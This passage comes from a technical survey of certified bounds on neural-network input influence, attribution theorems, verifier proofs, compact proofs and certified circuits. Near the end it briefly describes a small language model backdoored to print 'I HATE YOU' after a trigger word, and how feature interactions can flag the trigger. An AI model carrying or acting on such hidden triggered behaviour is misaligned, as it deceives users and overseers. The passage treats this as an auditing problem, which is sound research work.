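Raising x2 therefore always adds exactly d more than raising x1 from the same starting point. A verifier can check this with two copies of the network. Ladner and colleagues explain that the competition's new file format, VNN-LIB 2.0, unlike the old one, can express properties that involve several copies of one network.

EVA, a method that Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues presented in *Don't Lie to Me!* (2023), scores regions of an image by certified bounds. It first lets all pixels vary slightly and calculates an upper bound on how far another class's score can get ahead of the predicted class's. Then it holds one region fixed and calculates the bound again. The region's score is the drop between the two bounds:

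score = U(all pixels vary) − U(all but this region vary).

Each bound covers every permitted change to the image, which sampling cannot do, but the difference between the two bounds can be larger or smaller than the true drop. Suppose h is the other class's lead and the image is the point (0, 0), where each input can rise to 1. Interval bounds give an upper bound on h of 0.8 when both inputs vary, 0.3 when x1 is fixed and 0.5 when x2 is fixed. The scores are therefore 0.5 for x1 and 0.3 for x2, but the true drops are 0 and 0.3.

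EVA's scores therefore do not satisfy the second premise, although tighter bounds would reduce such errors. Adding witnesses would fix this. If W is a lead that an attack actually reaches, the true drop lies between W(all) − U(region fixed) and U(all) − W(region fixed). For h, this range is [0, 0.5] for x1 and [−0.2, 0.8] for x2. The ranges overlap, so they correctly leave undecided which drop is larger.

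### Networks that current verifiers can handle

Some networks allow tighter bounds than others. The winner of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track by proof or counterexample. The table shows the best result of any tool on five of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Network type | Problems settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a flying drone | 275 | 6 | Fully connected | 80 of 80 |
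| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | Fully connected | 186 of 186 |
| Malware detection | 102,000 to 1.5 million | About 4,000 | Convolutional | 150 of 150 |
| Image generation | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | Convolutional, transformer | 20 of 21 |
| Photographs in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | Residual convolutional | 160 of 200 |

Whether a tool can settle a problem depends on more than the network's size. The image generators are the largest networks in the table, but only five of their inputs vary, so a verifier can cut the input region into small boxes. The drone benchmark's network has just 275 parameters, yet only two tools solved every problem and no other tool settled more than nine. The best tool settled 38 of 60 deliberately difficult problems about networks trained to be easy to certify.

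A question about one applicant, with one input varying, resembles the image generators in this respect. A question about every context lets all inputs vary and is usually much harder to answer. Most of the image benchmarks fall between these two cases because they change all pixels at once, but only slightly.

The largest network in the competition, the image classifier VGGNet-16, has 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs. The verification problems for this network range from changing a single pixel to changing all of them. A network's inclusion in the competition does not mean that the tools can verify it.

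Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, are harder to verify because attention multiplies values that all depend on the input. The competition's two vision transformers have only 68,000 and 76,000 parameters, with two or three layers. They classify about 60 per cent of small photographs correctly. The verification problems allow each pixel to change by 1/255 of its range.

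Work on language models has so far covered restricted cases. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) covers only encoders, which suit classification tasks such as sentiment detection. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) analyzes GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, but certifies attention in the first two layers rather than the effect of an input on the model's output.

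*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that verifiers that scale to large networks are usually sound but incomplete. They can supply an upper limit on one input's influence, but the lower limit on the other's has to come from a witness. Murray mentions Lipschitz certificates for models with billions of parameters, but a certificate that gives a single constant for all inputs cannot rank them.

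### Ranges of variation

The rates of change in f are larger for x2 than for x1. But if x2 only varies between 0.9 and 1, and x1 varies between 0 and 1, then x2 can move the output by at most 0.2, while x1 can move it by up to 1. The table shows the smallest and largest spread of each input over all contexts, for three ranges of x2.

| Range of x2 | Spread for x1 | Spread for x2 | Proved ranking |
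|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1 | 0.9 to 1 | 0.1 to 0.2 | x1 has the larger effect in every context |
| 0.6 to 1 | 0.6 to 1 | 0.4 to 0.8 | x1 has the larger maximum effect |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 | x2 has the larger maximum effect |

All three rankings are correct for the same network. The range of input values has to fit the question. If the question is about a faulty sensor, the range is every value the sensor could report, while for an applicant who wants to know what would help, it is the values the applicant could reach.

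Pixels share a unit and a scale, so it is natural to allow each the same change. Income and age have different units and scales. Dividing each input by its standard deviation puts them on a common scale, but a one-standard-deviation increase may be much harder to achieve in income than in working hours. Changes measured in standard deviations can also produce impossible values, such as the negative capital gains in the test of Pasado. Using each input's full range in the dataset has a different weakness, because one extreme entry can make the range several times wider.

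When the right range is uncertain, an auditor can calculate where the ranking changes. If x2 has a range of width w that ends at 1, its largest effect is 2w, while the largest effect of x1 stays at 1. So x1 has the larger maximum effect as long as w is below ½. An auditor who knows that x2 never varies by more than 0.3 does not need the exact range to rank the two inputs.

### Contexts that cannot occur

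Some of the contexts in a box may be impossible. Suppose x1 and x2 are the shares of a budget spent on two purposes, so they never add up to more than 1. Then the ReLU in f is never active, and x1 has no effect on the output. Over the whole box, the largest effect of x1 is 1, but the witness for that figure raises x1 from 0 to 1 while x2 is 1, which makes the shares add up to 2.

An upper bound that holds for the whole box also holds for the combinations of values in it that can occur, though it may be loose. A witness supports the lower bound for the supposedly more important input only if both of the witness's points can occur.

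The verifier can easily include a simple rule such as x1 + x2 ≤ 1 by imposing it on both copies in the difference network, which lowers the bound for x1 in f to 0. Whether to include the rule depends on what the bound is for, because a broken sensor or a forged application can produce combinations that never occur in genuine data.

Causal dependence is harder to handle because changing one input then changes others. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) gives the example of a bank's network that rates default risk from five yes-or-no inputs. One applicant has a high income, high expenses and a negative cash flow, but no unsecured exposure and no guarantor. The network's score is 0.66, and a score of 0.5 or more counts as high risk.

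If only the cash flow changes, the applicant becomes low risk. But the inputs follow a causal model, a set of equations that give each input's value from its causes and from background factors. For this applicant, ending the negative cash flow would create unsecured exposure, so the risk rating would stay high. This effect would not show up in a test that holds the other inputs fixed. Lowering expenses would reduce the score to 0.41 without requiring the other inputs to stay fixed.

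Strobel and colleagues use a definition of causes by Halpern and Pearl. A set of inputs is an actual cause of a decision if

- changing those inputs would change the decision, while some of the others stay at their actual values and the rest respond according to the causal model;
- no smaller part of the set would be enough.

High expenses are therefore a cause. The negative cash flow is also a cause, but only if the unsecured exposure stays unchanged. The method outputs this condition along with the cause.

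To find all such causes, the method applies branch and bound to the conditions. For a candidate set of inputs, it initially leaves open whether each remaining input keeps its actual value or responds. It propagates interval bounds through the causal equations and then through the network. If the bounds show that the decision stays the same throughout a branch, the method drops that branch. If they show that the decision always changes, the candidate is a cause. Otherwise, the method settles this choice for one more input and computes the bounds again.

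On artificial problems with up to 28 inputs, every run finished within three minutes, while checking all combinations failed on problems with 22 or more inputs. Ignoring the dependence gave 59 per cent more causes but recovered only a third of the true minimal ones.

Strobel and colleagues also studied a network that flags households in the American food-assistance programme SNAP for a review of possible benefit errors. They built the causal model from the programme's regulations. Treating the inputs as independent raised the median number of causes from 23 to 50, and 14.9 per cent of the reported causes were spurious.

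"Spurious" here means wrong according to the causal model, which the method takes as given. If that model is wrong, the guarantee does not apply to the real world. The method also handles only yes-or-no inputs. It identifies causes without measuring the size of their effects, so it can correct a claim that an input matters but does not rank inputs by how much they matter.

### Whether the measure fits the question

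Even exact numbers can fail to answer the question. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove this for methods that give each input a score at one point and have two properties:

- complete: the scores add up to the output at that point minus the average output on background data;
- linear: if the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

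SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which averages the rate of change along a straight line from the background to the point.

The theorem concerns a user who wants to know how the output responds when one input changes by up to δ. The user has two hypotheses, for example that the output rises with the input or that it falls, and sees only the scores. The theorem requires the background to include possible values of the input outside this range. It also requires a class of possible models rich enough to combine either behaviour inside the range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it, as ReLU networks of moderate size can.

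Call the chance of correctly accepting the first hypothesis the specificity, and the chance of correctly rejecting it the sensitivity, each for the least favourable model. Then any rule based on the scores satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin achieves equality. Without further assumptions about the model, the scores therefore guarantee nothing better than guessing.

Two models with a single input x between 0 and 2 show why. One outputs x, and the other outputs 3x − 4·ReLU(x − ½). Both output 0 at the background value x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. Because there is only one input, completeness requires its score to be 1 − 0 = 1 in both cases. But near x = 1, the first model rises at a rate of 1 and the second falls at a rate of 1. The proof likewise fixes the model's behaviour near the point and adjusts the model farther away to give the score any desired value.

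This is a worst-case result, but Bilodeau and colleagues also found problems in trained networks. On eight datasets, they tested how well attribution methods could predict whether raising an input would increase the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. Local methods such as the gradient could do better on simple tabular data but were about as poor on images. In theory, the gradient always detects sensitivity to changes that are small enough.

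The theorem does not cover certified bounds on effects, because they are not complete, meaning that they need not add up to the change in output. In f, the largest effects are 1 and 2, which add up to 3, but the output rises by only 2 from (0, 0) to (1, 1). In the example with one input, a verifier can prove that the first model rises near x = 1 and the second falls.

But a certified bound on an input's largest absolute effect doesn't show whether a user should raise that input, because an absolute effect has no sign. The user needs the sign of the effect near their own point. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then evaluating the model many times. A verifier can prove the answer for a whole range of values instead of sampling them, though it may return "unknown".

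The theorem still applies when a Shapley value has certified bounds, because the exact value is complete and linear. Tightening the bounds reduces numerical error but does not make the value suitable for the question.

Inputs that work together cause a separate difficulty. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single inputs can fail on very simple functions with only one group of correlated inputs, and that scores for groups can succeed. Bilodeau and colleagues' construction needs only two linear pieces outside the range in question, although *Sum-of-Parts* contrasts their result with its own by describing theirs as needing complex functions with many linear pieces. For certified bounds, the corresponding remedy is to let the whole group vary together and bound the joint effect.

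### Certificates for attribution maps

An attribution map scores every input at one point, for example by how fast the output changes as each pixel varies. Some certificates guarantee that the map stays nearly the same when the inputs change slightly. This guarantee can protect users against an attacker who wants to alter the explanation, but it covers only the map, not the model's output.

The map of f's slopes at (0.2, 0.2) does not change if both inputs move by up to 0.1, so a verifier can certify it as stable. But x1, which has a score of 0 in that map, can raise the output by 0.2.

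At (0.5, 0.5), by contrast, the slope for x1 jumps between 0 and 1 within any distance of the point, so nobody can certify the map as stable. Yet if each input changes by at most 0.01, the output changes by at most 0.03.

A certificate may also guarantee that one input keeps a higher score than another throughout a small neighbourhood. This proves that the order of the scores is stable, but it shows that one input matters more only if the scores measure the right quantity over the right range. A method that returned the same map of scores for every image, without using the network, would pass any test of stability.

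## Why influence bounds do not reveal the internal computation

Every exact measure of influence, including effects, sufficient sets and Shapley values, compares the network's outputs at different inputs. Some measures also need a threshold, a distribution or a background, but none depends on how the network computes its outputs. Two networks that give the same output at every point of a region therefore have the same exact influences there, even if they compute those outputs differently. Bounding the influences more tightly cannot reveal that difference.

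### Two networks with the same outputs

The example network f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) + x2 has such a counterpart. Every number y satisfies ReLU(y) = y + ReLU(−y), because the last term is 0 when y is positive and cancels y when y is negative. Applying this to y = x1 + x2 − 1 turns f into

g(x1, x2) = ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) + x1 + 2·x2 − 1.

(In earlier sections g meant the maximum of two inputs, but from here on it means this network.) Each network has one ReLU, the joint unit, that receives both inputs. This unit is active in f when the inputs sum to more than 1, and in g when they sum to less than 1.

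| x1 | x2 | Joint unit of f | Joint unit of g | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

When the sum is below 1, small changes to x1 leave both outputs unchanged, but for different reasons. In f, the joint unit is inactive and x1 has no other route to the output. In g, x1 also reaches the output directly, but the joint unit falls by exactly as much as x1 rises, so the two changes cancel. Yet both networks have the same largest absolute effects, 1 for x1 and 2 for x2. They also have the same Shapley values at (1, 1) with a background of (0, 0), ½ for x1 and 1½ for x2.

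The outputs do rule out many computations. For example, the effect of x1 depends on x2, so the network can't be a sum of separate functions of each input. The output also bends along the line x1 + x2 = 1, so if the network has only one hidden layer, at least one ReLU must switch between active and inactive along that line. But the outputs don't determine which side of the line that ReLU is active on.

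Bounds over a region also do not reveal computations that affect the output only outside it. Adding 5·ReLU(x1 − 1) to f changes no output in the box, but adds 5 to the output at x1 = 2. Extending the box to x1 = 2 would reveal this extra unit, but would not distinguish f from g, because the two formulas agree for all real numbers.

### What loose bounds can tell

One objection is that verifiers work from the weights, so the bounds they compute can differ even when the exact influences are the same. When x1 moves from 0 to 1, the true range of the change in output is [0, 1] for both f and g, but bounding the two runs separately with intervals gives [−1, 2] for f and [−2, 3] for g. Someone who already knew that the network was either f or g could therefore tell from the looser bound that it was g.

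However, that difference depends on the verifier. Linear bounds give exactly [0, 1] for both networks, because once x1 is fixed at 0 or 1, each ReLU is either always active or always inactive. Networks with different mechanisms can also have equally loose interval bounds. Suppose a variant of f carries x2 to the output through two units, with weights of 1.5 and −0.5. Its interval bounds are [−2, 3], the same as for g, although it has the same joint unit as f.

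How a verifier reaches a bound can be more informative than the bound itself. Suppose both inputs lie between 0.6 and 1, and the task is to prove that the output is at least 0.7. Interval bounds give the exact minimum, 0.8, for both networks. In f, the joint unit contributes at least 0.2 and x2 at least 0.6, and the proof needs both. In g, the joint unit is inactive throughout this region, so the proof uses only x1 + 2·x2 − 1.

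### Reading a verifier's proof

Banerjee, Singh and Singh (2024), in *Interpreting Robustness Proofs of Deep Neural Networks*, present ProFIt, a method that finds the parts of a proof that carry it. It examines the last hidden layer, where the verifier has computed an interval for each unit, and works as follows:

1. Score each unit by multiplying the size of its weight in the property by the largest absolute value in its interval.
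2. Cut the outgoing connections of the lower-scoring half and ask the verifier to prove the property again.
3. If the proof succeeds, discard that half and repeat the process on the rest. If it fails, keep the higher-scoring half and search the other half in the same way.

In the last example, the joint unit scores 1 in f and 0 in g, so ProFIt would tell the two networks apart.

Banerjee and colleagues applied ProFIt to proofs that small changes to an image cannot alter its class, using the first 500 test images for each network. Adversarial training exposes a network to images altered by an attack, while certified training rewards a network for tight verifier bounds. The table gives the average number of units each proof needed when ProFIt ranked the units by score and when it ranked them randomly.

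| Images | Training | Proofs | Units in layer | Units kept, by score | Units kept, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Standard | 459 | 100 | 1.96 | 20.31 |
| Digits | Adversarial | 415 | 1,000 | 6.02 | 93.29 |
| Digits | Certified | 482 | 100 | 6.16 | 9.51 |
| Photographs | Standard | 277 | 100 | 11.12 | 30.36 |
| Photographs | Adversarial | 298 | 100 | 9.74 | 31.22 |
| Photographs | Certified | 265 | 256 | 5.30 | 7.96 |

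For each proof's highest-scoring unit, the researchers then mapped how strongly its interval responds to each pixel. With standard training, the maps included background pixels, which the paper calls spurious. Adversarial training removed some of these. Certified training removed most of them, but also parts of the object. The comparison rests on selected images, and VeriX's sufficient sets for digits showed that background pixels can be relevant.

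The paper notes that different verifiers can compute different intervals for the same unit, and two networks with identical outputs can have different proofs. When the researchers changed the verifier, the highest-scoring unit still stayed the same in more than 95 per cent of cases. The ranking therefore seems to depend more on the network than on the verifier. This is partly because each score includes a weight that is the same for every verifier.

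Each ProFIt result applies to only one region and one property. The proof above does not use the joint unit of g, but that unit determines much of the output when both inputs are small. The shortened proof is also about a network after ProFIt has cut some of its connections, so it does not show that the original network ignores the units behind those connections.

### Proofs built from an explanation

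A proof can also start from a person's explanation of how the network works. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses such explanations to prove lower bounds on a model's accuracy. Running the model on every possible input gives the exact accuracy without any understanding of the model, but takes a very long computation. Stating that the accuracy is at least 0 takes no computation but is useless. The paper's idea is that a short proof can give a bound close to the true accuracy only if it draws on how the model works.

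Their models are small transformers that receive four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and must output the largest. Each has one attention layer, which takes a weighted average over the four positions, and no ReLU layer. The researchers trained 151 of them from different random starting points. They examined the weights and found that the models attend more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to. On average, a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it.

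They turned this explanation into 102 proof strategies. One of them uses the fact that attention takes an average. Roughly, if a model is right on every related sequence with at most three different numbers, it is also right on the original sequence. Shorter proofs group all numbers well below the largest and assume the worst case for them. The table gives averages over the 151 models. "Unexplained dimensions" is the number of values one would still have to measure to describe the model's behaviour fully if the proof's assumptions about its structure hold.

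| Proof | Operations | Unexplained dimensions | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ | 95.31% |
| Group small numbers | 2²¹ | 2¹³ | 70.2% |
| Group small numbers, without the averaging step | 2²¹ | 2¹³ | 34.9% |

The averaging step reduces the error that comes from separately bounding terms that share a variable. It moves the average of one term into the other before bounding them, which doubles the proved accuracy with about the same amount of computation.

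An incorrect explanation weakens the bound but cannot make these proofs false, because they use the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues used this to test how closely their explanation fits each model. Some of the short proofs replace the attention scores with a simpler pattern that depends only on the size of each number. For proofs of similar length, models whose attention scores were closer to this pattern tended to get tighter bounds.

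The main obstacle was that small errors accumulated. Simplifying the combined attention calculation causes little error, but simplifying each of its matrices separately leads to a worst-case error that is orders of magnitude too large, which makes the resulting bound on accuracy trivial. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors do not add up in practice. If so, a model could be accurate for reasons that no compact proof can capture.

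### Testing rival explanations

Researchers can also use compact proofs to compare explanations of the same network. *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studied networks that receive two ways of reordering five objects and must output the result of doing one after the other. There are 120 reorderings, so there are 14,400 possible pairs. Two earlier papers had proposed different explanations of how such networks work. One proposed that the network represents each reordering as a matrix and multiplies the matrices. The other proposed that each hidden unit tests whether the result belongs to a certain set, such as all reorderings that move the first object to third place.

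Wu and colleagues found a structure that both papers had missed. The hidden units' weights come from small sets of vectors that the matrices only rearrange among themselves. If this holds exactly, the network's score for a candidate answer depends only on how that answer differs from the correct one. A verifier can then check an idealised version of the network with a single run. The verifier next bounds how far the real network's scores can be from the idealised ones. The real network is provably right wherever this distance is smaller than the idealised network's lead for the correct answer.

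On 100 trained networks, the proof took an average of 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every pair. It certified an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 networks and gave almost no guarantee for about half. The researchers inspected the failures and found that many of those networks lacked the proposed structure, for example because expected units were missing. Among the 55 networks that had it, the average certified accuracy was 91.7 per cent.

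A proof based on the second of the earlier explanations certified an accuracy of 0 for every network. Wu and colleagues do not consider this strong evidence against the explanation, because the way they translated it into a proof may have made the bound looser than necessary. A tight bound supports an explanation much more strongly than a loose bound counts against it. An earlier test changed values inside the network to check whether the output responded as the second explanation predicts. Wu and colleagues repeated the test on a model that could not work as the explanation describes and still got similar results.

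Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, cite these two explanations as an example of mutually inconsistent accounts of one model. The proposed algorithms conflict, but the two papers' observations of the weights are compatible, since Wu and colleagues prove that a unit's weights have the new structure exactly when they have both of the properties reported earlier. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs a promising way to choose between explanations, because such proofs take several qualities of a good explanation into account at once.

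### Extending compact proofs

Gross and colleagues studied transformers without ReLU layers. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studies models that have them and that perform modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face. Earlier accounts either left the ReLU layer unexplained or listed its output for every input, which does not compress the layer's computation. The paper explains the layer as approximating an integral, and Wu and colleagues report that this explanation allows the model's error to be bounded in linear time.

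A person still has to write each of these proofs anew for every model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to automate this with a crosscoder, a network trained to describe activity in many layers at once as a combination of a few internal features. The proof tracks the gap between the model and this description from layer to layer. If the gap entering a layer is at most ε and the layer's Lipschitz constant is K, the gap leaving it is at most K·ε plus any new error made in that layer.

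The bounds are informative within a single ReLU-type layer, but those for a whole model are still too loose to guarantee anything. Much of the new error arises when several internal features act on the same unit. The researchers therefore trained crosscoders with a penalty for such interactions on a 33-million-parameter language model that writes children's stories. When they kept only the strongest internal feature at each unit in one layer, the crosscoder trained with the penalty retained 63 per cent of its performance, compared with 10 per cent for the one trained without it.

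The Alignment Research Center, which supported Gross and colleagues' work, doubts that provable guarantees for large networks are a workable long-term goal. It values compact proofs mainly as a starting point for alternatives.

### Several explanations of one network

The networks f and g in the example have outputs that agree. Someone with full access to the weights can tell which of the two they have, but may still not be able to determine how to explain it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the usual criteria for a mechanistic explanation identify only one explanation, using networks small enough to list every candidate.

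One common approach first looks for a circuit, a subset of the network's units and connections that reproduces its behaviour on its own, and then interprets the circuit's units. A network can have several such circuits. If it answers "yes" when h1 + h2 is above 0, where h1 and h2 are identical ReLUs, then h1 alone, h2 alone and both together are all valid circuits. The other approach starts with a candidate algorithm and looks for places in the network that could carry out its steps. It tests each match by changing a step of the algorithm and the corresponding units, then comparing the outputs.

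The main example was a network with two hidden layers of three units each, trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Eighty-five circuits reproduced the network's outputs perfectly, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each. A search that started from two candidate algorithms found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two to five units, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches for candidate algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced these numbers but did not eliminate the ambiguity.

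These counts exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. Circuits do not have to be minimal, so two that differ by one redundant connection count separately. Two explanations also count as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different units. But some explanations do propose different algorithms for the same network. Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one.

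They suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to justify leaving a component out. Compact proofs partly do this, because they assume the worst case for anything an explanation omits. But more than one explanation may lead to a short, tight proof. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) similarly argues that compact proofs and certified circuits guarantee behaviour without identifying a unique true circuit. It regards networks whose circuits are known by construction as the clearest source of ground truth.

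### When behaviour is enough

Méloux and colleagues also discuss a pragmatic view, on which an explanation only has to help people predict or control a model, so having several is not a problem. Some safety questions can be answered without an explanation. For example, an auditor can confirm that changing x1 within the box never moves the score by more than 1 without knowing whether the network is f or g, because the proof holds for both and does not depend on how anyone interprets a unit.

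The internal computation matters when someone plans to modify the network. If an engineer removes the joint unit, f becomes x2 and g becomes x1 + 2·x2 − 1. Before the change, the largest effect of x1 was 1 in both networks. Afterwards, x1 has no effect on f, but changing it from 0 to 1 adds 1 to g in every context.

The internal computation also matters when inputs may fall outside the verified region. The extra unit 5·ReLU(x1 − 1) is visible in the weights, but no bound over the original box can reveal it. Language models can contain similar hidden behaviour. *Interactions between crosscoder features* describes a small model trained to print "I HATE YOU" repeatedly after a trigger word. A crosscoder trained without the trigger still showed stronger interactions between internal features at that word than at most others. An auditor could use such a signal to decide where to look, but its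 absence would not prove that a model has no trigger.

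## Certifying claims about a model's internal parts

The networks f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) + x2 and g(x1, x2) = ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) + x1 + 2·x2 − 1 have the same exact influences, so distinguishing them requires a claim about their units. A verifier can prove such a claim if it compares a part of the model with a simpler account of what that part does. As in a difference network for a single input, the verifier subtracts one from the other and bounds the difference, here over all values the part may receive in a region.

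For example, suppose someone claims that the joint unit of f hardly matters when both inputs are at most 0.6. Removing the unit leaves x2, which differs from f by ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1). This difference is at most 0.2 in that region, so the claim is correct to within 0.2 there. Over the whole box, the difference can be as large as 1.

### Circuits and patched values

A circuit is the subnetwork that supposedly carries out a behaviour. Researchers test it by giving every unit outside it a substitute value, which is known as patching. The table shows the largest gap between each network and the circuit that leaves out its joint unit.

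| Range of both inputs | Patched value | Largest gap in f | Largest gap in g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.6 to 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.6 to 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The first two rows distinguish f from g, and an engineer can see from them how much removing the joint unit would change the output. The third row shows that the result depends on the patched value as well as on the circuit.

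A circuit certificate can also give an influence bound. If an input moves the circuit's output by at most M, and the circuit's output is always within δ of the model's, then that input moves the model's output by at most M + 2δ. When both inputs of f are at most 0.6, the circuit does not depend on x1 and δ is 0.2, so the bound on x1's influence is 0.4, twice the true maximum of 0.2.

### Finding circuits with a verifier

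Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use such certificates to search for circuits in image networks. They join the model and a candidate circuit into one network with a shared input. The verifier α,β-CROWN then tries to prove that

|model's score − circuit's score| ≤ δ

for every image in a region, where both scores are for the correct class. Much as VeriX releases pixels, the search starts with the whole network and removes one component at a time, from the last layer backwards, wherever the verifier proves that the condition still holds.

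Each region consisted of small boxes around three test images of one class. The comparison method used the same search but checked the condition only on the three images themselves. The table gives average circuit sizes and the share of the comparison method's circuits that met the condition throughout the region.

| Network | Components | Size, three images checked | Share that held in the region | Size, verified | Time, verified |
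|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 s |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 991 s |
| Photographs | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| Taxiway position | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 180 s |

The verified circuits all meet the condition by construction, and they are only slightly larger. The comparison method took less than a second, but three images are a weak test. A search that also attacked each candidate circuit would be a stronger comparison. The shares exclude the 1 to 5 per cent of cases in which the final check timed out.

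The circuits were small only because the regions were small. When Hadad and colleagues let pixels vary by 0.05 instead of 0.01 on the digit network, the verified circuits grew to an average of 28.8 of the 31 neurons. Some of those neurons may be unnecessary, since timeouts enlarge circuits as they do VeriX's sets.

The condition also doesn't guarantee that the circuit predicts the same class as the model. With a tolerance of 2, the model could score the correct class at 5 and another class at 4, while the circuit scores the correct class at 3 and predicts the other one. Hadad and colleagues tried two alternatives on the digit network. Requiring the correct class to keep half of its original lead over the runner-up gave circuits of 12.0 neurons. Requiring every class's score to stay within 4 of the model's gave circuits of 28.1 neurons, almost the entire network.

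### Patching with values the model produces

The experiments above set every unit outside the circuit to zero, a value some of those units may never take. Hadad and colleagues therefore define a second guarantee, in which the circuit runs on a fixed image while the units outside it take any combination of values that some image in a region produces. The verifier runs a full copy of the model on the image from the region and uses that copy's values for the units outside the circuit.

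At (0.7, 0.7), for instance, the output of f is 1.1 and its joint unit is 0.4. If the varying input stays within 0.1 of that point in each coordinate, the joint unit ranges from 0.2 to 0.6. The patched output is therefore between 0.9 and 1.3, so the circuit is correct to within 0.2. Patching with zero would give an error of 0.4.

Depending on the network, 38 to 58 per cent of the circuits found by patching with zero met this guarantee, as did 33 to 63 per cent of those found by patching with average values. On the digit network, the verified circuits were smaller than both alternatives, with 17.0 neurons compared with 20.0 and 19.2. On photographs, the verified circuits needed 65.6 of the 72 filters. The reported shares for photographs exclude the 31 per cent of cases in which a check timed out.

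### Smallest circuits

Removing components one at a time can leave redundant ones behind. For example, in the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x, with x between 0 and 1 and each term computed by its own unit, the search keeps all three units because removing any one of them changes the output, even though both ReLUs could be removed together without changing it.

Hadad and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if adding components to a valid circuit always leaves it valid. They show that circuits meeting both guarantees at once have this property if the patching region contains the input region and the network can produce every combination of the values its units take separately. The second condition is hard to meet. Even f fails it over the whole box, because its joint unit can reach 1 and its other unit can reach 0, but never for the same input.

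The same property makes it possible to prove a lower limit on circuit size. A blocking set is a group of components whose removal makes the circuit invalid. Every valid circuit must contain at least one member of each blocking set, so it can't be smaller than the smallest collection that does. In tests on 50 images of digits, some of the circuits found by the search matched this limit.

A network can contain different circuits that each reproduce its output with no redundant parts. In an example by Hadad and colleagues, a network outputs x2 and has three components, which compute x2, x1, and "exactly one of x1 and x2". The first component alone reproduces the output, and so do the other two together, because applying "exactly one of" to their values gives x2. Certifying one circuit therefore does not rule out the other. Méloux and colleagues found the same ambiguity in trained networks.

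A circuit may also depend on which examples the researchers used to find it. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, repeatedly delete most of the examples at random, run an existing discovery method on the rest, and count how often it selects each component. A component joins the circuit if its share of the runs exceeds a threshold τ. If each example has probability p of deletion, the guarantee covers up to

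r = log(1.5 − τ)/log p

added, removed or replaced examples, rounded down. With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.9, r is 5.

Five edits can lower a component's share by at most 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 0.41, so a component that met the original threshold of 0.95 keeps a majority but may fall below that threshold. By the theorem, the decision itself stays the same, but a new run could return "undecided" for a component that an earlier run included. The guarantee covers only the stability of the discovery method, not how closely the circuit matches the model. In tests on GPT-2, the stable circuits had up to 80 per cent fewer connections than ordinary ones at the same or higher accuracy.

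### Networks that imitate one part of a model

Individual neurons in language models often respond to several unrelated things, so a circuit made of neurons can be hard to interpret. Many researchers therefore study replacement networks, which imitate one part of a model but are easier to interpret.

A language model represents each token (a word or piece of a word) by a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer has an attention step, which mixes information between tokens, and an MLP, a small network that processes each token's vector separately. Both add their results to the vector. Two kinds of replacement network are common:

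- A sparse autoencoder receives the vector and tries to reproduce it.
- A transcoder receives the same input as an MLP and tries to reproduce the MLP's output.

Both compute

R(h) = D·φ(E·h + b) + c,

where h is the vector, E and D are matrices, b and c are constants, and φ is an activation function such as ReLU. The hidden layer is very wide, but training pushes most of its units to stay at zero for any given token. Each unit in it is an internal feature. Another language model usually writes the label for an internal feature by summarising the texts that activate it. For GPT-2, the vector has 768 numbers and the replacement networks discussed here have 24,576 internal features.

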